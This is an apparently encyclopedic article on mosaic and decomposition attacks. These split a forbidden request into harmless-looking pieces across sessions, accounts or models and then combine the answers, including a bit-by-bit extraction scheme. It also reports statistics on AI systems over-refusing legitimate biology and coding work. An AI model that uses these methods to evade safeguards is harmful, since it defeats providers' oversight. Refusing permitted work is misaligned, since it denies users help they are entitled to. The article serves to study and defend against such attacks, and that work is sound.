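# Mosaic and decomposition attacks: assembling prohibited AI outputs from permitted pieces

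## Refusals, filters and what they judge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer written requests. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. A model that can explain school chemistry has usually learned some dangerous chemistry too, so the companies that operate chatbots train the model to decline certain requests and run separate programs that check the text going in and coming out. A mosaic or decomposition attack gets round these safeguards by splitting a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless, then combining the answers. Whether it works depends a good deal on how much text each safeguard checks before making a decision.

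### Refusal training and filters

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up harmful knowledge in the process. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by giving it examples of good replies and rewarding it for producing more like them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution, a public document about how the model should behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on a mix of real and invented conversations, some of which test the model with prompts meant to trick it into helping.

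A refusal is therefore a learned behavior rather than a programmed rule that applies every time, and a model can refuse too rarely or too often. Without its other safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to the most severe biology requests in OpenAI's tests and 0.970 on more ambiguous ones. On harmless biology requests, it scored 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, slightly worse than the previous model.

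A filter, or classifier, is a second program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable and can stop a reply before the user reads it. It is usually smaller than the chatbot's model and needs less computing power. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how separate the model and its safeguards are. They have identical model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in safeguards. The public gets Fable, while vetted organisations get Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity.

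The layers can also fail separately. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant of OpenAI's model, with the biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused them all, and OpenAI later supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test even without the filters.

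*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, found that attackers had persuaded the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words such as food flavourings. The output filter missed this because it had no access to the request. The paper therefore replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, alongside the conversation that prompted it.

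That took about 50% more computing in the team's first version. They reduced the extra computing by adding a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, a fast first tier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower second tier decides whether a given reply falls into a prohibited category.

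Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function f that takes a string of text x. P is the set of all strings the provider permits. If x is in P, then f(x) = x, and the text passes through unchanged. If it isn't, f(x) = x′, where x′ is some permitted string such as "I am unable to answer". The definition covers both a keyword list and a sophisticated AI judge. In either case the only input is x, so the filter doesn't take into account who sent it, what they asked yesterday or what they plan to do with the answer.

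### Sessions, accounts and the layers in use

How much text x contains depends on where the conversation begins and ends. A model produces each reply from its context window, the text it can process at once. This includes the user's messages so far, the model's earlier replies, any attached documents and the operator's hidden instructions. A session is one conversation with its own context. A new chat starts without the text of the old one, unless the product copies notes from earlier chats into the new context. Software can also send requests straight to a model through a programming interface, or API, and many of those requests include no earlier conversation.

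An account is the identity under which someone runs sessions, usually tied to an email address or a payment card. One account may hold thousands of sessions, and one person may hold several accounts. A business that builds its own app on a model may send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI therefore offers a "safety identifier", a label that the business can attach to each end user's requests so that a ban applies to the right person. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reminds businesses to stop blocked users from opening another account.

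The table sets out what each kind of safeguard has to work with.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Everything in the current context window | Other sessions |
| Input filter | The user's message | The reply |
| Output filter | The model's reply | The request behind it |
| Exchange classifier | The reply together with the conversation before it | Other sessions |
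| Account-level enforcement | Warning signs gathered from one account's activity | Other accounts, and activity that raised no warning |

A per-query refusal is a safeguard that judges one exchange without access to the others, whether the model or a filter does the refusing. The safeguards in the first four rows can all work this way, and they must when a user opens a new session for every question.

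The leading companies run several of these layers together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption of threats, meaning investigation after the event. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

When its systems rate an account as higher risk, OpenAI can add monitoring, switch the model to a stricter boundary that refuses more borderline requests, cut off access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ban the account. Anthropic reports in *System Trust and Reporting* that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Those bans cover every sort of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the total is a poor guide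 to how many people were seeking dangerous knowledge.

Both companies know that the first four rows leave a gap. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts, products and tools, and the company has begun to give its monitors more context from outside the current conversation for accounts it considers risky. Monitors that keep evidence from earlier queries are called stateful, and they are still uncommon. Even a company that wants to link requests may be technically unable to. OpenAI has a separate monitor that watches for the model itself overstepping a user's instructions. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can check each of them but cannot connect them into one history.

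### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each case a score for how suspicious it looks, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the reply or raises an alarm. Suppose a detector gives three harmful conversations scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five harmless ones scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The operator sets the threshold at 0.6.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches. Here it catches two of three, so recall is 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. Because the same detector can produce either pair of numbers, a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

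AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Three harmful and five harmless cases make fifteen pairs. The harmful case at 0.9 scores higher than all five harmless ones, the case at 0.7 higher than four and the case at 0.4 higher than three, so the harmful case scores higher in twelve of the fifteen pairs and the AUC is 0.8. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a company with millions of users needs thresholds at which false alarms are very rare. A detector with a high AUC may still catch few attacks at those thresholds.

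SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on shows the same tradeoff. Recall, the share of requests refused among those SecureBio thought the system should refuse, was 82.9%, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the false-positive rate also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Ordinary traffic needs much lower false-positive rates. The newest system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the 2025 version refused 0.38%. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false-positive rates. Recall on real traffic is much harder to measure, since nobody has a list of the attacks that got through.

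### Dual use

Some mistakes would remain even with a far better classifier, because some information is dual-use, meaning it has both good and bad uses. A locksmith's apprentice, a homeowner who has lost the key and a burglar can all ask how to open a common type of door lock in exactly the same words. The question alone doesn't reveal which of them is asking, and the correct answer is the same for all three.

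Computer security has many such cases, because a defender looking for weak points in a system does much of what an attacker does. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes breaking into systems as part of an authorised test. Anthropic says that only context, such as who is doing the work and with whose permission, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one. Its filters don't have that context, so they are designed to block the whole group.

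Filters also block some requests that are probably fine. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this the safety margin, a deliberately low threshold that accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. The company gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier release, and soon afterwards added a classifier against one newly reported way around the safeguards. The classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. A margin like this can catch a question that looks slightly suspicious, but it does little about one that looks entirely ordinary unless the company is willing to block ordinary questions.

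### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce the forbidden text itself, despite its training and the filters. A narrow jailbreak works for one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers worry about most, works across most of the forbidden questions in a field.

One family of jailbreaks, which Cunningham and colleagues call reconstruction attacks, closely resembles mosaic attacks. The user breaks a forbidden question into fragments, scatters them through a long, innocent-looking prompt, and has the model reassemble the question and answer it. But the splitting happens within a single request and the model writes the whole forbidden answer, so an exchange classifier has a complete answer to detect. In paid tests by people trying to break the systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries against the older pair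 of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate.

Jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse as well. The same team tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions using two jailbreaks that combined fragments with disguised replies. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who asks plain questions and gets plain answers avoids this loss, at least on the individual questions.

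### Three answers and a factory

A harmless example shows the difference. A company is about to build a factory and has published a shortlist of four towns: Arden, Belmere, Corran and Dunley. It has already chosen Dunley but will not announce this for a month. Until then, its chatbot for suppliers and job-seekers may discuss the factory's power supply, use of ports and plans for local labour, but must not name the chosen site.

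A land speculator wants the name early. If the speculator asks for it directly, the chatbot refuses. A jailbreak would be a trick that makes the chatbot give the name anyway, for example by hiding it in the first letters of a poem. A good exchange classifier has a fair chance of stopping that, because the name can still be read from the reply.

The speculator instead asks three dull questions about the factory: how much electricity it will use, how its goods will leave, and whether the company will hire locally. The chatbot answers that the factory will use about 60 megawatts, so the speculator rules out Arden, where the grid can't supply that much. The goods will leave by sea from a port in the same town, which rules out Belmere because it is inland. The company expects to recruit 300 trained welders who already live nearby, and Corran has hardly any, so only Dunley is left.

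Each question and its answer form one piece. Any one piece alone leaves three towns possible, and a supplier or a welder might well have asked the same question. A filter that looks for town names passes all three answers because the chatbot never names the town. A much more sophisticated filter that checks whether each answer reveals the site also passes them, because no single answer does. The speculator works out the site on paper by combining the answers with some local knowledge that the chatbot did not supply.

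If all three questions come in one session, a safeguard that reads the whole conversation has all three answers, and could reach the same conclusion if it also knew which town lacks what. If the speculator opens a new session for each question, only a safeguard that keeps records across the account can see them together. If the speculator uses three accounts, a reviewer could read the full history of any one of them and find only an ordinary question about a factory.

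## What counts as a mosaic or decomposition attack

The speculator's three questions about the factory have every part of a decomposition attack. The provider forbids the complete result, here the name of the chosen town. The safeguards allow each piece when they judge it alone. In other attacks, a piece may be one step of a larger task. Somebody then combines the pieces outside the model, so the forbidden result never appears in a reply.

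Joining the pieces takes knowledge of which ones matter and how they fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues call the structure. The speculator had to realise that power, a port and welders distinguished the four towns, and had to know what each town lacked. Whoever splits the task is the decomposer, and whoever joins the answers is the assembler. The speculator did both jobs, but a second model could do either. An ordinary tool can also be the assembler. Glukhov and colleagues note that if a chatbot writes instructions for an email system, the system may carry out several permitted instructions whose combined effect the provider would never allow. They also think a user could sometimes get the structure from the model itself.

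The same team introduced the term "mosaic prompt" in 2023 for an attack in which a user queries a model in separate contexts and combines the permitted outputs into a forbidden one. Their examples are malware assembled from the outputs of ordinary programming requests. "Decomposition attack" is a broader term that also covers splitting a task within one conversation or across several models.

Without some limit, the definition would be far too broad, because any forbidden text consists of letters and every chatbot may print letters. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who knew which letters to ask for, and in what order, would already have the text. An assembly therefore counts as an attack only if the pieces supply something the assembler lacked.

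### The mosaic in secrecy law

"Mosaic" is an older term from American disputes over government secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, which may withhold certain kinds, including some that bear on national security. In 1982 FBI director William Webster published an article about a test called Operation Mosaic. The appeals court judges in *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) recount its finding that facts that looked harmless in one released record could expose a source or an investigation once readers combined them with records released at another time or with what they already knew.

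The U.S. Supreme Court accepted much the same reasoning in CIA v. Sims (1985), a case about MKULTRA, a Cold War programme in which outside researchers studied brainwashing and interrogation for the CIA. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold their institutions' names, because an observer who knew the project could often identify the researchers from the institution. The CIA had already named many of the 80 institutions, but the Court did not think this obliged it to name the rest. An agency could therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" because a reader might use it to work out protected information.

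The justices added that explaining why a fact must stay secret could give a foreign intelligence agency useful information. A chatbot's refusal can also reveal information. If the factory's chatbot answered questions about power and welders but refused to discuss ports, the speculator would learn that the port mattered.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates the theory as a fact about the world, which hardly anyone disputes, from the theory as an argument in court, which is how litigants usually offer it. David Pozen had made a similar complaint in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He considers the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies relied on it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and applied it in ways that nobody could disprove. An agency can always suggest that some unknown adversary might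 combine a fact with other unknown facts. By the same reasoning, a company that refused every question that might be part of something harmful would refuse nearly everything.

The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction obey a law against injuring people. In his 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley points out that the law only covers harm a robot knows about. A criminal could divide a poisoning among several robots, so that each performs an innocent-looking part and none can recognise the crime. Glukhov and colleagues cite this as an early description of their own attack.

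### Four ways to spread the pieces

Asimov's criminal spread the work over several robots. A chatbot user can spread it in four ways, each of which leaves the provider with a different amount of evidence.

The simplest way to split the request is to ask all three questions in one conversation. The provider then lacks only the speculator's purpose and local knowledge. The split works when a safeguard gives too little weight to earlier turns, or when the pieces look harmless even together.

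If a user asks each question in a new session, the pieces appear together only in the account's records, where they may be mixed in with hundreds of unrelated questions.

When an attack is split across three accounts, no single account's record contains all of it. The company still handles all the text, but it needs a reason to connect the accounts, such as a shared payment card, the same network address or closely timed requests. Otherwise it would have to compare users with one another. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and finding the whole attack would require looking at groups of three. Many of the groups that seem to fit would be strangers asking ordinary questions.

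The speculator can also split the questions among different models, asking the factory's chatbot about power, asking another company's general assistant about ports, and asking about welders on a model that anyone can download and run at home. Each company then has at most one piece, however good its records are. Companies could pool what they know, but none of them has a record of the questions asked on the speculator's own computer. Mixing models also lets attackers use a capable model that refuses harmful requests for the difficult pieces and a weaker one that refuses nothing for the rest.

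### Jailbreaks that also split the task

Several jailbreaks also split a request or spread it out, and writers sometimes group them with decomposition attacks. In these jailbreaks, though, at least one reply would break the provider's rules if a perfect judge read it together with the conversation before it. A filter could in principle catch that reply, even if present filters miss it.

Crescendo, a 2024 method from Microsoft researchers, begins with harmless conversation and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps, often by building on the model's own earlier replies. The speculator might ask the factory's chatbot about port towns in general, then about the shortlist, and finally coax it into drafting the announcement. The last reply would then contain the name Dunley. In DrAttack, a reconstruction attack from the same year, the model reassembles the forbidden request from fragments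 and answers it, so the speculator would again get the name in a reply.

Multi-turn requests for malicious code come closer to the border. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, to measure how well code-writing models resist them. They chose 13 categories of malicious software, wrote 387 short descriptions of specific threats, and had a language model turn these into 1,821 openly harmful requests. They then used known jailbreak techniques to produce 5,430 disguised versions, and generated 3,601 conversations that each split a harmful task into up to five steps.

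Each turn in these conversations is labeled benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, depending on how dangerous the exchange has become. "Malicious" means that the conversation explicitly enables a malicious goal. At that stage, the model has an openly harmful request and all the turns that led to it in its context, and there is a harmful reply for an output filter to detect. But Zhou and colleagues also describe sequences in which every request seems innocuous and the harm comes only from running the results in order. These sequences do count as decomposition attacks, carried out within a single session.

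The tested models, mostly from 2024, did badly. Closed commercial models refused between 13% and 54.5% of the test prompts on average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the best open model before any retraining, refused 49%, compared with an average of 88.2% across four older public collections of malicious coding requests. Refusal rates were much lower in conversations than for single prompts, falling by 54.1 percentage points for the Qwen model, 45 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for a Claude Haiku model.

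Zhou and colleagues also added jailbreak techniques to the steps in the conversations, so part of these drops may come from those techniques rather than from splitting.

A light form of retraining on MoCHA's examples raised the Qwen model's refusal rate from 49% to 79.8%, while its average score on ordinary coding tests fell only from 80.1 to 79.3. Those tests measure whether the model can still program, not how often it wrongly refuses innocent questions about security. A user can also get around whatever the model has learned about judging whole conversations by starting a new session for each step.

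### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to the speculator, who wanted the forbidden name, asked for the pieces and joined them. Other people can leave nearly the same records without doing all three.

Suppose a haulier asks the factory's chatbot how the goods will leave, and a welder who has never met the haulier asks it about jobs. Together they have two of the three pieces, but neither has combined anything, so it would be odd to call their questions an attack. If instead they are partners who agreed to ask one question each, they have carried out a decomposition attack over two accounts, even though the provider's records can be identical in both cases.

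In another version, the haulier and the welder innocently post their answers on a public forum, where a journalist finds them, adds the power figure from elsewhere, and names Dunley. This reveals the secret, although nobody who used the chatbot was attacking it. Such cases are easier under secrecy law, where it doesn't matter much who requested a record, because an agency that releases one has to expect any reader, including a hostile one. A chatbot, however, gives its answer to one person, and the pieces stay separate unless somebody combines them.

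A student of industrial geography might spend a year asking the chatbot about power supply, shipping and skilled labour in the region. By the end, the student's account would hold every piece the speculator wanted and a good deal more, and the student could probably name the town. Most people would call this learning. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* (2005), Pozen observed that people always make mosaics when they take in information. A rule against holding facts that can be combined would therefore forbid education. Yet a patient speculator who asked questions in the order of a textbook would look the same to the provider as the student does.

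The search-engine case is hard to classify for a different reason, because the chatbot supplies only one of the three pieces. A speculator asks it only about electricity, and finds the rest in a port authority's plans and a newspaper interview about recruitment. Even a complete record of the chatbot's conversations would show only one ordinary question. If the definition required every piece to come from a model, this case would fall outside it. But the original speculator also brought outside knowledge, about which town had a weak grid and which was inland, and Webster's FBI test counted what the requester already knew. An assembler nearly always adds something, so it is more useful to ask how much the model's pieces improved the speculator's chances. If the chatbot's figure for electricity was already in the newspaper, it didn't improve them.

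### Intent, use or result

How we classify these cases depends on what makes several questions one request. Intent best matches ordinary moral judgement, since it separates the partners from the strangers and the speculator from the student. But it is also the hardest criterion for a provider to observe, and it can change. If the student decides in the eleventh month to bet on land in Dunley, the earlier questions were innocent when asked, but the answers are as useful for the bet as if the student had planned it from the start.

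In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic instead asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude usually can't verify what users say about their purposes. It should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, and it may carry out others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic suggests that this exercise can also help when users split a harmful task into innocent-seeming chunks. It should help Claude catch a piece that few honest people need. But nearly all of 1,000 people asking how the factory's goods will leave would be hauliers and suppliers, so the best policy is to answer, and the speculator gets the piece too.

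Use, meaning what somebody eventually does with the answers, is easier to establish than intent, but it happens after a filter has to decide. It suits a later investigation, when the provider can trace a land purchase or a working piece of malware back to an account.

The assembled result is the only one of these standards that a program could check from records alone. The program would combine the answers and test whether the provider would have refused to give the combination in one reply, without guessing at anyone's motives. This test would count the speculator's three answers as one forbidden disclosure, but it would count the student's too. If it ran across accounts, it would also flag the haulier and the welder.

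American court cases show how far such a standard can stretch. Pozen's most egregious example, in the same interview, was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft, in which the government used mosaic reasoning to close a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public instead of examining the danger in each hearing. He preferred Gerstein v. Department of Justice, in which a reporter had asked for summary statistics on a type of FBI search warrant. The government argued that adversaries could use the figures to adapt, but the court analysed that claim for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to name the specific prohibited output and show that the specific answers add up to it. This can establish that the answers gave something away, but calling it an attack still requires a judgement about intent.

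Defining these attacks also requires deciding which answers to consider together. American law on police searches has faced the same problem. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, explains that until 2012 courts judged each step of an investigation separately. In United States v. Jones, a GPS tracking case, five justices wrote or joined opinions that looked at the steps as a group. According to the legal site Just Security, the opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor considered how long the monitoring lasted and how much and what kind of information it gathered. Judges in such a case at least know which steps belong together, because one investigation took them all, but a chatbot provider has to decide which questions to group, and over how many weeks and accounts, before it can judge them.

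## The argument that judging single queries cannot be enough

Most filters judge each exchange alone, which avoids the problem of grouping questions. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that no safeguard of this kind can guarantee that a user won't obtain a forbidden result, however accurate its judgements are. The argument has five premises.

1. Some harmful results consist of a structure applied to pieces.
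2. Any policy that keeps the model useful permits each of those pieces.
3. The filter judges each exchange alone.
4. The attacker has the structure or can get it.
5. The attacker needs the guarded model for the pieces.

Suppose premises 1 to 4 are true. An attacker who knows the structure works out which pieces to ask for and requests each one in a new session. The filter checks each exchange separately and allows each piece because its policy permits it. The attacker then joins the pieces outside the model and has the forbidden result, even though the filter applied its policy correctly to everything it received.

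Whether this matters depends on premise 5. Getting around a filter lets attackers do more harm only if they can't easily get the pieces from a textbook, a search engine or an unguarded model.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 91 tasks that meet these conditions by design. The guarded model refuses each task when asked directly. A model on the attacker's own computer can't complete the task alone, but it can split the task into two or more requests that a per-query filter should allow. The combined answers complete the task, though no single one does. The tasks require 365 distinct pieces, and the team also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. The premises can therefore all hold at once. But the team included only tasks that met the conditions, so the collection can't be used to estimate what share of harmful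 tasks meet them.

### What is proved and what is argued

Section by section, the 2023 paper mixes theorems with informal argument, and the part about splitting is informal. With P again standing for the set of strings the provider permits, Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden string w as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

where S is the structure, w lies outside P, and every piece eᵢ lies inside it. In the factory example, w is the statement that the company has chosen Dunley. The pieces are the answers about power, the port and welders, and S is the rule "cross out every town that fails a requirement", together with the speculator's knowledge of what each town lacks. The user obtains each piece in a separate context, so when the filter checks e₂ it has no access to e₁, e₃ or S. It returns all three answers unchanged and never receives w.

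Even a filter that could decide perfectly whether any string belongs to P would return all three answers, so Sun and colleagues conclude that better classification of the current request can't solve the problem.

The theorems in the 2023 paper instead concern whether a filter can judge even one string correctly. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a chosen set, unless the set contains all behaviours or none. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to models that write code, but concede that real computers and real replies are finite, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that if replies have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so a perfect filter for a fixed policy exists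 in principle, although finding it may be impractical. The theorem also sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate. Amer and colleagues don't analyse mosaic attacks, and the perfect filter they describe would also pass the speculator's answers.

The other theorem in the 2023 paper concerns disguised outputs. If the user might hold the key to any code, a filter that reads only the reply can't distinguish innocent text from encoded forbidden text, so it must permit everything or nothing. The mosaic argument doesn't depend on encoding, because the forbidden text never appears in any reply, even in encoded form.

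Glukhov and colleagues rely on the principle of compositionality, an idea from the philosophy of language that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts. They infer that anyone can break a forbidden text into permitted parts, since the parts can be as small as letters, and a useful model must be able to print letters.

This establishes less than it seems to. Single letters don't help an attacker, who would already need the text to know which ones to ask for. Two halves of a forbidden recipe would help a great deal, but a decent filter would refuse both. The argument needs pieces small enough for the policy to permit and large enough to help the attacker, and compositionality doesn't guarantee that such pieces exist for a given task. They exist in the factory example, and Glukhov and colleagues give plausible examples from malicious software,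 but each new kind of harm needs to be examined separately.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the narrower claim that checking components separately can't guarantee the safety of an AI system that combines several tools or capabilities. In its model, a rule may require several capabilities at once. Suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing new, but a system with both reaches f. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known of the phenomenon.

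The paper also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, and 42.6% contained a step that required more than one earlier result at once. This supports the idea that useful results often take the form of a structure applied to pieces, but because the tasks were ordinary, it is not evidence about whether a filter would permit the pieces of a harmful result.

### One bit per exchange

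Glukhov and colleagues consider the strictest output filter that leaves a model any use, one that permits only two replies. Suppose the factory's chatbot can answer only "Yes" or "No". The speculator tells it to convert the name of the chosen town into binary digits and reply "Yes" if the first digit is 1 and "No" if it is 0. The speculator then asks for each further digit in a new session. Computers usually store a letter as eight binary digits, so the six letters of Dunley take 48 sessions. A speculator who already has the shortlist needs only two sessions, because two yes-or-no answers can pick out one of four towns.

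A reply chosen from k possible replies can carry at most log₂ k bits of information. Two permitted replies therefore allow up to one bit per exchange, and the limit is zero only when the chatbot gives everyone the same reply. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter working alone can prevent extraction only by permitting a single reply.

One bit at a time is slow, since a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 exchanges. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the cost changes with the width of the channel. Suppose an attacker must identify one text out of K equally likely ones, and each answer leaks I bits about it. Keeping the chance of error below ε then takes at least

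((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. For a text of 1,000 bits and a 1% chance of error, that is 989 queries at one bit each and 9,890 at a tenth of a bit. Narrowing the channel makes extraction more expensive without making it impossible.

Kaneko and Baldwin also attacked seven models to extract hidden instructions, forbidden answers and knowledge that developers had tried to delete. When the attacks adjusted each question based on earlier replies, halving the information leaked per query roughly doubled the number of queries needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who could also read the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. These totals depend on the particular jailbreaks and extraction methods, so they are a poor guide to how many queries a mosaic attack would need, but the inverse relationship between leakage and queries is more general.

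The two-reply attack assumes that the model can work out the forbidden answer, encode it exactly, and then obey a conditional instruction about what to print. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and thought that models "soon to come" might not. *Position*, the version published at a machine learning conference (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), describes an exchange in which GPT-4 Turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models failed to recognise them as harmful.

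The attack also assumes that nobody checks the request. All 48 of the speculator's questions refer to the secret site, so an input filter, an exchange classifier or the model itself could reject every one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on weak input checks. This makes it much easier to stop than the three dull questions about power, ports and welders, which contain nothing an input filter would flag.

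Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that there can be language models for which no efficient input filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This doesn't show that the filters on any particular chatbot will fail.

### Refusing more of the pieces

Premise 2, that any useful policy permits the pieces, is the most open to dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it informally in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, is an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing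 to write any emails.

In *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, a summary of the mosaic paper, co-author Shumailov (2023) suggests that harm may depend more on the intended use of information than on its content. If so, no set of permitted strings can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, because the same string can be harmful in one use and harmless in another.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a filter can classify it from the output alone. Premise 2 is strongest when many honest people want the pieces.

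Premise 2 also has to hold for every piece the attacker needs. Refusing one essential piece stops that version of the attack. If the factory's chatbot stopped discussing ports, the speculator would still have two candidate towns, Belmere and Dunley. But hauliers would lose a useful answer, and the speculator might find another question that separates the towns, such as whether the site will need defences against high tides. The provider would then have to refuse that too. How far the provider can take these refusals depends on how many substitute questions exist and how many honest users want them answered.

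There is some evidence from biology that AI systems that catch more hazards also refuse more legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each one received 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate work and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate work more often than the hazards. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations.

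Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to alarming words, which were common in the honest tasks. The comparison favors filters in one respect, because a careful analyst could find the hazard by examining the attached file, whereas a true mosaic piece contains no hidden hazard.

Providers also disagree about what to permit. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each, and found outright refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model that refuses most of these prompts may still be very useful to people who don't design proteins, so "any policy that keeps the model useful" covers a wide range of policies. When one company refuses a piece, an attacker can take it to another that permits it, provided the second company's model is good enough.

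The same study found that a model doesn't need to refuse often to refuse the right prompts. Weidener and colleagues grouped the prompts in threes, applying the same design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the best at separating the risky prompts from the harmless ones but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Better judgement can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals when a request names something dangerous, but the speculator's questions don't.

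The policy could also depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users get answers that have both good and bad uses. The set P then differs from one person to the next, and a laboratory may be able to get a piece that a stranger can't. The proposal is high-level, and it would burden students, hobbyists and small firms that can't easily prove who they are. It also wouldn't restrict pieces too ordinary for anyone to put behind a check.

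Glukhov and colleagues themselves describe the most restrictive policy. The provider writes a fixed list of approved templates, such as a request to draft an email to a named person about a named subject, and the system matches whatever the user types to the nearest one. If the provider also assigns one reply to each request, the model becomes a lookup table, and staff can read every entry in advance. The two-reply attack fails against this policy because no template asks for a binary digit.

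Even then, the provider has to check combinations, since a table containing the three factory answers would reveal Dunley. A table of 1,000 entries contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Glukhov and colleagues think the checking could take an unreasonable amount of work, and they acknowledge that such a table would be far less useful than a chatbot.

### Judging each exchange alone

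Premise 3 describes a design choice that a provider can change. The conclusion that attackers can avoid the filter follows only for safeguards that ignore earlier queries, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) call stateless in *TwinGate*. Narayanan and Kapoor think reviewing an account afterwards is a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to consider and sometimes a real attack to compare them with.

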